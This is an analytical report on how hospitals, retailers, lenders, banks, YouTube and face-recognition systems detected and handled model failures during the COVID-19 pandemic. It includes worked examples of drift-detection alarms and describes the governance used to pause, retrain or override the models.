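Michigan paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). Singh, a co-author, said that nurses had found the level of alerts "untenable" (*Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, an article from IHPI, the university's health policy institute).

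According to Finlayson and colleagues in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, the hospital's governing committee for clinical AI made the decision. One of them chaired the committee, which was evidently the Clinical Intelligence Committee that IHPI says Singh headed. Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* makes it responsible for governing AI tools in clinical systems and hospital operations. The nurses' complaints therefore reached a standing body whose job included deciding what to do about a model. Staff at Knight Capital had no comparable guidance on how to respond when their router failed.

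The accounts differ on how much the hospital switched off. Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee deactivated and decommissioned the model, while Wong and colleagues write that the hospital paused the alerts. The second description fits the data better, because Kamran and colleagues later analysed scores for adult hospital stays at Michigan up to December 2020. The model apparently kept scoring patients after nurses stopped receiving alerts.

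No published account mentions a replacement for the alerts. Nurses and doctors still had to recognise sepsis themselves, because the alerts had only been advice. Before models like Epic's, many hospitals used simpler rules based on signs such as temperature and heart rate, but there is no record of whether Michigan went back to them.

The alerts later returned, but the date is also missing from the record. Singh described the threshold of 6 in the present tense when the 24-hospital study came out in November 2021, which suggests that the alerts were back within about 19 months. They were certainly back by late 2024. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues report that Michigan used the original model for live alerts until it installed a second version, and their data on that version begin on 11 November 2024.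 The committee's conditions for restarting the alerts are unknown.

### Alert numbers at 24 hospitals

Wong and colleagues wanted to know whether the nurses' complaints matched a real rise in alerts, and whether other hospitals had seen one too. They collected the model's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, between 3 November 2019 and 25 April 2020. They applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day. They lined up the hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case rather than by calendar date.

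The main comparison is between the week that began 21 days before the first case and the week that began 21 days after it. The number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, largely because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert on a given day therefore more than doubled, from 9% to 21%. This share generally rose at larger hospitals, while the change varied more at smaller ones.

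Some of the rise in the share comes from the fall in patient numbers. Patients in hospital for a planned operation tend to be less ill, so sending them home leaves a sicker group behind. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have had an alert, the original 953 alerts would have amounted to only 14% of the remaining patients. The rest of the increase, from 14% to 21%, came from 410 additional alerts a day.

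The count therefore supports the nurses' complaints. It may understate their extra work, because it leaves out repeated alerts for the same patient on the same day.

### An illustration: when an automatic alarm would have gone off

The weekly figures that Wong and colleagues published are enough to estimate when a simple alarm would have detected the change. The calculation below is for a hypothetical alarm that none of the hospitals ran. It uses a control limit, a common tool in factory quality control, set at the average of a normal period plus three standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much the weekly figures usually vary.

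The normal period here is the eight weeks before the first case. Alerts averaged 920.6 a day with a standard deviation of 42.2, so the limit is 920.6 + 3 × 42.2, or about 1,047 a day. The share of patients with an alert averaged 9.03% with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points, so its limit is about 10.3%.

| Week starting | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients alerted |
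|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight weeks before | 10,194 | 921 | 9.0% |
| Day 0 (first case) | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | **10.6%** |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | **15.2%** |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | **1,363** | **20.5%** |
| Day 28 | 6,475 | **1,478** | **22.8%** |
| Alarm limit | | 1,047 | 10.3% |

Figures in bold are above their limit. The share crosses its limit in the week starting on day 7, and the number of alerts crosses its limit in the week starting on day 21. A weekly figure is complete only when the week ends, so the alarm on the share would have gone off around day 14 and the alarm on the number of alerts around day 28. Michigan paused its alerts between those two dates, after three to four weeks. An alarm on the share might have given the committee one to two weeks' notice. An alarm on the number of alerts would probably have only repeated what the nurses had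 already reported.

The early alarm, though, would have gone off before nurses had any extra alerts to deal with. In the week starting on day 7, the hospitals produced 911 alerts a day, slightly fewer than usual, and the share rose only because there were fewer patients. The alarm would have correctly detected that the hospitals' patients had changed, but a committee might reasonably have left the model running. Cancelling planned operations for another reason, such as a holiday, could set off the same alarm.

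Small changes in the data or the calculation could shift the date of the later alarm. In the week starting on day 14, the number of alerts was only five short of the limit. The calculation divides the sum of squared deviations by seven, as is usual for a sample of eight. Dividing by eight would lower the limit to 1,039 and bring the alarm forward by a week. Eight weeks are too few to show how much alert numbers normally vary, or how often such an alarm would go off falsely.

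The figures also pool 24 hospitals, which smooths out random variation. A single hospital's numbers would vary more, so its limits would have to be wider and its alarm might come later. The choice of measure and period also benefits from hindsight. A hospital in January 2020 would not have known to watch the share of patients alerted, and it might have been watching dozens of models at once.

### Why more alerts need not mean worse ones

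In a letter, Finlayson and colleagues called the alerts spurious and blamed a shift in the data caused by the pandemic. The 24-hospital study, which Singh also co-wrote, appeared four months later. It described such a shift only as a possible cause and acknowledged that it had not measured the model's accuracy. Suchi Saria, another author of the letter, gave her affiliation as Bayesian Health, a company that makes a competing sepsis system. Her affiliation is a reason to prefer the study's more cautious wording, though it does not make the letter wrong.

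The extra alerts could have been accurate. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so a model that flagged more patients as in danger was at least partly right. But the alerts could still have been of little use, because hospitals had built their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, which antibiotics can treat, and COVID-19 is viral. Wong and colleagues add that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short of time.

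Later evidence suggests the model ranked patients about as well as before. Lyons and colleagues (2023) studied more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022. Kamran and colleagues cite the study's finding that the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it about equally well whether or not the patients had COVID-19, although the number of alerts differed greatly.

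These findings are compatible because the usual measure of accuracy, the AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. If every patient's score doubled, the order and the AUROC would stay the same, but every patient who had scored between 3 and 6 would now set off an alert.

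If something like this happened in April 2020, Michigan could in principle have kept the alerts and raised the threshold. That would have reduced the nurses' workload while still flagging the patients with the highest scores. Choosing the new threshold would have been difficult because, unlike a pause, it required an estimate of how many sepsis cases the alerts would then miss. That estimate depends on confirmed diagnoses, and the hospital would have had few of these from the new conditions.

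### The model's weak record before the pandemic

Pausing a model does less harm if it was not helping much. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, before COVID-19. Its AUROC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. A patient who triggered an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis at some point in the rest of the stay, Singh said in IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Staff would have had to check eight patients with alerts to find one case.

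Doctors already knew about many of those cases. The alerts were most likely to help patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, but they flagged only 183 such patients, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Kamran and colleagues looked into why the model added so little. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020 and varied when they stopped counting predictions.

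| Predictions counted | AUROC | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% |

Signs that staff suspected sepsis included an order for antibiotics or for a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood. Before staff took any such step, the model did no better than guessing, probably because antibiotics were among its inputs, so its score rose after a doctor had already begun to act. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. So in ordinary times, the staff who would have to work without alerts during the pause usually acted before the model gave useful warning. Nobody measured whether they still did so in the overcrowded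 wards of April 2020.

In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the earlier validation had used a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and said a higher one would suit ordinary doctors and nurses. This is a fair point about thresholds in general, but Michigan used a threshold of 6 in practice, and that was within Epic's recommended range. Changing the threshold also cannot improve the AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds.

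Epic has better evidence from MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. MetroHealth randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care, either with or without the model's warnings shown to staff. Barey told Siwicki that patients with sepsis received antibiotics almost an hour sooner when staff saw the warnings. MetroHealth had also organised a team of doctors and pharmacists to respond, so the trial tested the model and the team together.

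The Michigan and MetroHealth results may both be right. Lyons and colleagues found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, as Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Michigan's hospital takes many such patients. COVID-19 made hospital patients sicker everywhere, so on this evidence the model would do worse in other hospitals too.

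### Whether hospitals can now monitor and stop their models

After the pause, Finlayson and colleagues drew up a checklist that divides the work between clinicians and a governance committee. Clinicians report models that sudden events may have affected. The committee tracks performance and tells people who raised concerns how it responded. For a sudden event such as a new disease, the possible remedies include switching the model off temporarily and retraining it. Another suggestion in the checklist is to run a model in a new setting with its output hidden from staff before anyone relies on it.

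Some large academic hospitals now have similar arrangements. Michigan's committee was still active in March 2025, when its chair, Michael Burns, spoke to a faculty committee, according to the University of Michigan Faculty Senate's *2025 03 19 MAAC minutes* (2025). Duke Health has built evaluation, oversight and continuing monitoring into its operations (Duke-Margolis, 2026). Stanford's process covers each model from the choice of problem through to monitoring, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026). Vanderbilt puts every tool that contains AI, including office software, through one review process, a member of its staff told the Digital Medicine Society.

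These hospitals are describing their own procedures, and they have unusually large research staffs. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, a guide for such institutions, is much less positive, saying that most academic medical centres cannot yet claim both to know which AI tools they have deployed and to have the structures to govern them. This is a judgement rather than a count, but it matters because a hospital cannot pause a model if nobody knows it is running.

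The Epic model's history also shows how slowly hospitals act on poor results. According to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*, some switched it off, and at others doctors learned to ignore the alerts. But Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version in August 2025. Another 95, with 731 hospitals between them, had moved to the second version, released in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues add that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without first testing them on their own patients.

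The second version is better but still produces many false alarms. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own past patients. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, a health system in Georgia, so a threshold that works in one hospital can be badly wrong in another. An alarm that tracks the number of alerts would also need limits set locally.

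Hospitals may now find it harder to pause the alerts because they depend on them. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to run the old and new versions silently, side by side, before using either for alerts, but they couldn't because the four health systems relied on the alerts for patient care. When the new version took over, the old one kept calculating scores in the background. A hospital that does this can roll back to the old version, but that version was less accurate at every site and was originally trained on data from before the pandemic.

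## Shopping, lending and content moderation models in 2020

Michigan's hospital was unusual in switching off its sepsis alerts. Most companies that spoke publicly about their models' trouble in the pandemic kept the models running, and either retrained them or let people and simple rules correct the output. Pausing a model requires another way to do its job. Nurses and doctors could still look for sepsis themselves, but a grocery delivery company cannot send someone to check every shelf before a customer orders. A shopping model's mistakes also do little harm, so a model that has become much worse may still be better than none.

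Online lenders to small businesses were the main exception. Many stopped lending in the second half of March 2020, mostly because they could no longer raise money to lend.

The shopping examples may overstate how well companies responded, because they come largely from managers who spoke to journalists once they had a repair to describe. A company that shelved a failing model had little reason to announce it.

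### Instacart retrains its model on ten days of data

Instacart is an American company whose workers, called shoppers, collect groceries from ordinary shops and deliver them. Customers order through an app, but an order does not reserve the goods, so a model estimates the chance that a shopper will find each product in each shop. When the chance is low, the app suggests that the customer choose a replacement in advance.

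In mid-March 2020 customers began to strip the shelves of toilet paper, hand sanitiser, eggs and cheese. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reports that a measure of how many items shoppers found fell from 93% to 61%. Instacart's engineers learned from the fall that the model needed retraining. Vanian does not say when they learned this or give a date for the first retrained model, so how long Instacart took to respond is unknown.

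The engineers' main change was to cut the model's training data from several weeks of shoppers' reports to at most ten days. If the world had changed a week ago, three quarters of the reports in a four-week training set would predate the change, compared with three tenths in a ten-day set. The shorter period makes estimates less reliable for products that few people buy, because ten days may contain hardly any reports about them. The engineers also recalculated the predictions every hour instead of every three hours and adjusted the model's settings.

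By 9 June the measure was back up to about 85%, so Instacart had regained 24 of the 32 points it lost. Some of that recovery probably came from shops restocking their shelves, which would have raised the measure even with the old model.

Retraining was practical because shoppers mark each item as found or not found, usually soon after the prediction, so every order supplies new training data. But a model needs many of these reports before it adapts. Instacart later described a faster override. The app offers a product only if its estimated chance of being in stock is above a threshold, and engineers can change that threshold immediately for one retailer, place or type of product while the model adapts. Raising it means that shoppers find a larger share of what customers order, but it also hides some products that are in stock.

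Instacart has seen smaller versions of the same problem during floods in New York and a shortage of baby formula. Thresholds suit such local events well. The company does not say when it introduced the thresholds, so they may not have existed in March 2020. It also added "low stock" labels, which leave the decision to the customer.

### An illustration: how many items it takes to detect the fall

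The Instacart figures are enough to estimate how quickly an alarm could have detected the change if it had happened overnight. The hypothetical calculation below assumes that the chance of finding an item was 93% before the change and 61% after it, and that each item is an independent check.

The alarm keeps a running score. A missing item is 5.6 times as likely after the change as before it (39% against 7%), so it adds ln(0.39/0.07), or 1.72, to the score. A found item is less likely than before, so it changes the score by ln(0.61/0.93), or −0.42. The score never goes below zero. In normal times found items keep pulling it back down, but after the change it rises on average by

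I = 0.61 · ln(0.61/0.93) + 0.39 · ln(0.39/0.07) ≈ 0.41

per item. Statisticians call I the information per check. To keep false alarms down to about one in every N checks, the alarm should go off when the score reaches ln(N). For one false alarm per million checks, that limit is 13.8. A standard approximation for the shortest average delay that any alarm could achieve is then

delay ≈ ln(N) / I = 13.8 / 0.41 ≈ 34 items

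That is only a few grocery orders. Even a much stricter limit of one false alarm per billion checks would raise the delay to about 50 items.

Real reports, however, are not independent. If a shop runs out of toilet paper, every shopper there reports the same shortage, so 34 reports from that shop contain much less information than 34 from different places. The change was also less sudden than in the calculation. A fall from 93% to 90% provides only about 0.006 units of information per item, so detecting it would take roughly 2,240 items and an alarm set for a fall of that size.

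Even 2,240 reports are not many for a national delivery company, so Instacart could have known quickly that something had changed. It must have spent most of its response finding a fix and collecting enough new data to train on.

### Models whose users could ignore them

Some companies needed no formal decision to override a model because people already reviewed its output before it reached customers. At the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, algorithms recommend garments to thousands of stylists, who choose what to send. Pressman (2020), in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*, reports that the company's sales of leggings, yoga pants and similar clothes rose by 350% in one quarter as customers worked from home. The algorithms had not yet adjusted to the change, so the stylists had to rely more on their own sense of what customers wanted.

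Nurses at Michigan could also overrule their model, but less easily than a stylist can pass over a poor recommendation, because a nurse may be blamed for ignoring a correct alert.

Facebook's translation software had no such person between it and the reader. The pandemic brought new vocabulary, and Joelle Pineau, a head of AI research at the company, said at the same event that her colleagues had to adapt the system very quickly. She did not describe a pause. Pausing the software would have left readers with no translation, and a translation with one wrong word is often still usable.

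### Why lenders find out late

A lender takes much longer than Instacart to learn whether its model is right. A borrower who loses their income in March may miss the first payment in April, and lenders usually wait for several missed payments before they record a default. If a credit model became inaccurate in March 2020, the lender might therefore have had no clear evidence of it until the summer.

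Payment holidays delayed the evidence further. US regulators did not expect banks to mark a loan as past due because of a payment deferral granted for COVID-19, according to K&L Gates' *COVID-19* (2020), a law firm's summary of the new rules. A borrower who had lost their job could then look the same in the bank's records as one who had paid in full, which made the recorded outcomes misleading as well as late. If a bank retrained its model on these outcomes and counted every loan that was not past due as a success, the new model might have underestimated how much unemployment raises the risk of default.

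Since outcomes arrive late, lenders also watch the mix of applicants. A common measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The lender sorts applicants into bands by credit score and compares the share now in each band, a, with the share it expected from past data, e:

PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a/e)

The index is zero when the shares are the same and grows as they differ more. In the following invented example, the share of applicants with low scores doubles.

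| Score band | Expected share, e | Actual share, a | (a − e) · ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Middle | 60% | 50% | 0.018 |
| High | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.226 |

By convention, lenders treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable and act when it exceeds 0.25. Here it is about 0.23, so a lender following the convention would only keep watching, even though twice as many applicants as expected now look risky. The 0.25 threshold doesn't account for how much money the change puts at risk.

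The PSI also misses a pure concept shift, as any check on inputs does, because the scores come from the inputs. Suppose the default rate doubles in each of the three bands, from 10%, 4% and 1% to 20%, 8% and 2%, while the bands keep their expected shares. The lender's overall default rate rises from 4.6% to 9.2%, but the PSI stays at zero.

Something similar happened to online lenders in March 2020. *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2021) examines a platform that passes applications from small American businesses to dozens of online lenders. Applicants that month looked safer than those of March 2019. Their average personal credit score was 671, up from 652, and their average bank balance was about $26,600, up from $18,100. But the balances came from the previous three months' statements, so they mostly described business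 before the lockdowns. A restaurant could have had a good winter but no customers by the time it applied. A check on inputs might have detected a change, but one that suggested lower risk.

### What UK banks reported

The best count of affected models comes from a Bank of England survey in August 2020. The Bank received 32 responses but excluded six from insurers because they were too few to represent the insurance industry. The remaining 26 banks held about 88% of UK bank assets, according to the Bank's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021).

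Nine of the 26 banks (about 35%) reported that the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse, and only two (8%) reported an improvement (Bholat, Thew and Gharbawi, 2021, *How Has the Covid-19 Crisis Impacted the Use of Machine Learning*). The answers distinguish only between small and large effects and cover all of a bank's models together, so a bank with one poor marketing model could have given the same answer as a bank with a failing credit model. Some banks may also not have known yet how their models had been affected, because many borrowers were still on payment holidays five months after the first lockdown.

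*The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020), an earlier account of the survey, attributes the poorer performance to changes such as rising unemployment and mortgage payment holidays. As a result, banks had to recalibrate both machine learning and traditional statistical models, adjusting them so that their predicted rates matched current conditions. The survey results do not include a count of models that banks paused. Half of the banks expected machine learning to become more important to them because of the pandemic, and none expected it to become less important.

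Lenders made Bounce Back Loans without assessing whether businesses could repay, because the UK government guaranteed 100% of each loan. Businesses submitted more than 1.6 million applications between March and October 2020. Some banks used machine learning to process government-backed applications faster, but the government had taken on the default risk that a credit model normally estimates.

### Correcting a bank's model by hand

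Banks can also override a model. If a model trained on ordinary years estimates that 2% of loans to hotels will default, a bank that knows the hotels have closed might set aside enough money to cover defaults on 10%. Bankers call this an overlay or a post-model adjustment.

Accounting rules gave banks a reason to make such corrections in 2020. Under the IFRS 9 standard, banks use economic forecasts to estimate their expected losses and set aside money to cover them. Bholat and colleagues note that the shock was so extreme that these forecasts needed amending. They do not report how large the changes were or how many banks made them by hand.

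An adjustment is quick and can include facts missing from past data, such as a lockdown announced yesterday. However, it depends on somebody's judgement, and a bank has an interest in a low estimate of its losses. An adjustment can also stay in place after the reason for it has gone. Engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study described chatbot filters that tend to remain in the same way.

Current UK rules address the risk of biased judgement. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects each bank to have policies for what to do when a model under-performs and procedures for independently reviewing any adjustment. *Model risk management principles for banks* records that, while drafting these rules, the PRA changed the wording to accept that adjustments are an important way of managing risk. UK supervisors thus treat adjustments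 as a normal tool that needs checking.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced their main guidance on model risk. Under the new *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a model that no longer performs as expected may need "overlays, adjustment, or redevelopment". The choice depends on the bank's own policy. This list does not include switching the model off, although the guidance elsewhere mentions limits on a model's use. Banks may also use a model before they have finished validating it if the business need is urgent, but they should then pay more attention to its limitations. That would cover a model hurriedly retrained after a shock.

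The US guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring at the same time. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies also plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including the kinds the new guidance excludes. A separate OCC framework (2026) advises bank examiners on what it terms "Super Intelligence", including its use in credit decisions, and has sections on human control and performance monitoring.

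### The online lenders that stopped

Online lenders provide the clearest examples of pauses in this period. The first lender dropped out of the platform that Ben-David and colleagues studied on 14 March 2020, the day after the US president declared a national emergency. Many others followed soon after 17 March. The platform received about twice as many applications that month as a year earlier, but the chance that an applicant with given characteristics would receive an offer fell from 48.2% to 14.4%. By the last week of March, lenders were making 80% fewer loans than in February.

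Ben-David and colleagues conclude that these lenders' main reason was a lack of money rather than distrust of their models. Some people in the industry did doubt the models. The head of Fundera, an online marketplace for business loans, told the Wall Street Journal that "there is no model that can predict today" whether he would get a dollar back.

Their argument rests partly on how the lenders stopped. The typical lender kept accepting the same share of applicants as in February until its offers suddenly fell to almost none. Terms on the loans that lenders still offered barely changed until the last week of March. A lender worried about risk would instead be expected to refuse the weakest applicants first and charge others more.

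The other part of the argument relies on comparing different lenders' answers to the same applicant, since the platform sent each application to 5.5 lenders on average. Before the crisis, the lenders with the riskiest customers were the most willing to make an offer. After 12 March that difference disappeared, and cautious lenders continued to make offers to businesses that lenders with riskier customers turned down. The lenders with the riskiest customers also tended to stop lending first, which makes sense if their existing borrowers had begun to miss payments and their funds had run out.

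Ben-David and colleagues accept that they cannot distinguish lenders that ran out of money from lenders that suddenly lost confidence in their models. The two causes may also have been connected. Online lenders have no deposits, so they must borrow from investors or sell loans to them, and investors withdrew partly because they, too, could not tell who would repay. In early April, some of the riskier notes backed by loans from Kabbage, a large online lender, sold for about 6% of their face value, a price that reflected panic more than any careful estimate of defaults. By mid-July they traded at 90%.

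Funding contracts gave this market something like a circuit breaker. Many lenders sell their loans to a trust, which buys them with investors' money and uses the repayments to buy more. If too many of the loans go bad, the trust must stop buying loans and use the repayments to pay investors back. Six such arrangements for small-business loans had reached this point by June. Under other contracts, a lender can lose its credit when late payments exceed a weekly limit. As with the hedge funds of August 2007, outsiders had set these limits to protect their own money, and the limits applied regardless of the lender's opinion of its model.

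Missed payments could trigger a stop this quickly because many small businesses make frequent payments on online loans. At OnDeck, another large lender, the share of loans with overdue payments rose from 7.6% at the end of December to 22% at the end of March. Loans no more than two weeks late accounted for the increase. Label delay in lending therefore depends on the product. A missed weekly payment is an early warning, though it does not show whether the borrower will eventually default.

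### How long the lenders' pauses lasted

OnDeck first stopped lending to certain industries, limited how much some customers could draw and raised its lending standards. deBanked's *OnDeck Reports Q1 Net Loss of $59M, Suspends Non-PPP Lending Activities* (2020) reports that by 30 April the company had suspended its ordinary lending and expected the volume of its own loans to fall by 80% or more in the second quarter. It had not yet broken any of its funders' limits, so no contract had forced it to stop. Its chief executive named "liquidity and capital preservation" as the priority, according to American Banker's *OnDeck sharply curtails lending as delinquencies mount*.

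Kabbage stopped more abruptly. Its chief executive told staff in an e-mail on a Friday that "as of last night, all lending has been turned off", Banking Dive reports. One customer's credit line was cut from $22,000 to nothing without notice. In a public statement on 2 April, the chief executive dated the pause to 29 March and said it was meant to prepare the company's systems for government-backed loans. But 29 March was a Sunday, and the e-mail put the stop on a Thursday. Kabbage also told Bloomberg that it had cut off credit to save cash, which suggests that this was its first reason and the government scheme its second.

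Several lenders fell back on that scheme, the Paycheck Protection Program. By 8 May Kabbage had processed $3.5 billion of the program's loans, more than the $2.8 billion it had lent in all of 2019. It put its software and staff back to use on these government-guaranteed loans while its own lending remained off. However, only four lenders on the platform made this switch.

Most of the restart dates are missing. *Online Lenders Struggling as the Economic Crisis Deepens* (Donato, 2020) reported that Kabbage and the payments company Square were still not lending at all in mid-May, and that OnDeck had paused most of its lending. Kabbage's pause therefore lasted at least six and a half weeks. For other lenders the stop was permanent. An industry report cited by Ben-David and colleagues found only six of 16 online small-business lenders still operating in the third quarter of 2020. OnDeck, once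 worth $1.6 billion, agreed in July to be sold for $90 million.

Banks faced the same uncertainty about borrowers, but did not stop lending in this way. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found that banks' small-business lending grew in the first quarter from a year earlier, and that their approval rate did not change. This supports the funding explanation, because banks can lend out deposits. Banks also often know their customers and take collateral, so they depend less on a model's score. In consumer credit, lenders mostly restricted credit. The Philadelphia Fed's *How Has the COVID-19 Pandemic Affected the Supply of Consumer Credit?* (2020) found that offers to new customers fell quickly from mid-March, and that many lenders paused programmes that raised existing customers' credit limits.

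A lender risks its own money on each prediction, as the property company Zillow did when it bought homes at prices its model had helped to set. This gives the lender a strong reason to stop early, but it also means that a stop may be better evidence about the lender's finances than about the model.

### YouTube loses its reviewers

The pandemic left YouTube without the human reviewers who corrected its moderation model. The model flagged videos that might break the rules, and reviewers then decided whether to remove them. In a normal quarter, reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos.

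On 16 March 2020 YouTube announced that, because it was reducing staff at its offices, automated systems would start removing some videos without human review. It warned the same day that the systems would remove some videos that broke no rules. YouTube made the change before any error rate had moved. Checking the software's accuracy the week before would have given no warning, because the software had not changed and the problem was a shortage of people to correct its mistakes.

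*Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options YouTube had. YouTube could limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could check, which would keep mistakes rare but leave more harmful videos online, or it could let its software remove more videos on its own. It chose the second and accepted an especially high rate of mistakes on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

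YouTube also reduced the harm that mistaken removals did to video owners. Normally, when YouTube removes a video for breaking the rules, it gives the owner a strike, which is a formal penalty. It stopped giving strikes for removals that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that the video broke a rule. It also assigned extra staff to appeals.

The table compares the first quarter of 2020 with the second. Tubefilter (2020) gives the number of removals, and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* gives the number of appeals. YouTube published the share of appeals that succeeded. The last row is the product of the two rows above it.

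| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos restored | about 41,500 | about 162,500 |

Removals rose 1.9-fold, slightly less than the "more than double" that YouTube reported. Restored videos rose about fourfold. The comparison probably slightly understates the change because the new arrangement was already in place for the last two weeks of March.

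These figures do not measure how many of the 11.4 million removals were mistakes. Owners appealed against fewer than 3% of them. People who know they broke a rule are less likely to appeal, so the share of mistakes was probably below 50%. But the 162,500 restored videos are a minimum, because owners who received no strike had less reason to appeal. *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) quotes a passage in which Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that a significant proportion of the extra videos removed had broken no rules.

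YouTube's choice is defensible because it can restore a video it removed by mistake, but nobody can undo the harm from a video that people have already watched. This argument is stronger for child safety than for milder offences. YouTube did not publish an estimate of how many additional harmful videos the software caught, so outsiders cannot judge whether they justified the mistaken removals.

In September 2020, about six months after the switch, Mohan said YouTube was bringing back more human reviewers. The company sent them first to the areas where their decisions mattered most. Their return also helped the software, which learns from reviewers' decisions and had been receiving fewer of them. The return was still only partial on 23 April 2021, when YouTube announced that it would continue to rely more on automation because infections were rising again in some parts of the world.

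## Face recognition after masks became common, 2020 to 2022

When phones failed to recognise owners wearing masks, the owners knew at once that the rejection was wrong. There was no label delay, unlike in lending, where payment holidays hid borrowers' difficulties from lenders for months in 2020. Face recognition also already had fallbacks, such as passcodes on phones and officers at airports. Apple and the British and American border agencies therefore kept their software running and relied on these fallbacks, or asked people to lower their masks.

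### How software decides that two faces match

Phone unlocking and automatic passport gates both use one-to-one matching, which checks whether a new photo shows the same person as a stored one. The software turns each photo into a template, a set of numbers describing the face. It then scores how similar the two templates are and accepts the match if the score reaches a threshold, T.

The software can reject the right person, which is a false non-match, or accept the wrong one, which is a false match. Testers measure the two error rates like this:

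FNMR(T) = share of same-person pairs that score below T

FMR(T) = share of different-person pairs that score T or higher

Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more legitimate users. Most operators apply one threshold to everybody.

A mask changes a person's photo but not their identity, so the spread of masks was a covariate shift. Rolling back a face recognition system would not have fixed the problem.

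### Masks drawn on five million photos

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing test of face recognition software. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) uses it to measure how masks affected 89 algorithms. Developers had submitted these algorithms by mid-March 2020, without expecting a test on masked faces.

The researchers had no large collection of photos of people in masks, so they added masks digitally to 5.2 million webcam photos of travellers entering the United States. They used software to locate points on each face and then drew a plain mask over it. They compared these pictures with about 1 million unmasked photos from applications for immigration benefits, much as a passport gate compares a masked traveller with a passport photo. The masks were light blue or black, were either round or as wide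 as the face, and reached one of three heights on the nose.

Each algorithm's threshold was fixed at the level where 1 in 100,000 impostors would pass without a mask, and the same threshold was used for masked faces. The most accurate algorithms wrongly rejected about 0.3% of uncovered faces and about 5% of faces with the largest mask, which hid around 70% of the face. Many other algorithms that had wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of uncovered faces rejected between 20% and 50% of masked ones.

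The best algorithms had error rates close to 5%, and some had rates above 50%, but NIST misleadingly wrote in a press release that "even the best" had error rates between 5% and 50%. The following table shows false non-match rates for three companies' algorithms on faces with a wide, light-blue mask.

| Algorithm | No mask | Mask below the nose | Mask at a typical height | Mask near the eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
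| Deepglint | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Innovatrics | 0.6% | 5.4% | 22.1% | 31.2% |
| Idemia | 1.1% | 20.5% | 64.7% | 69.7% |

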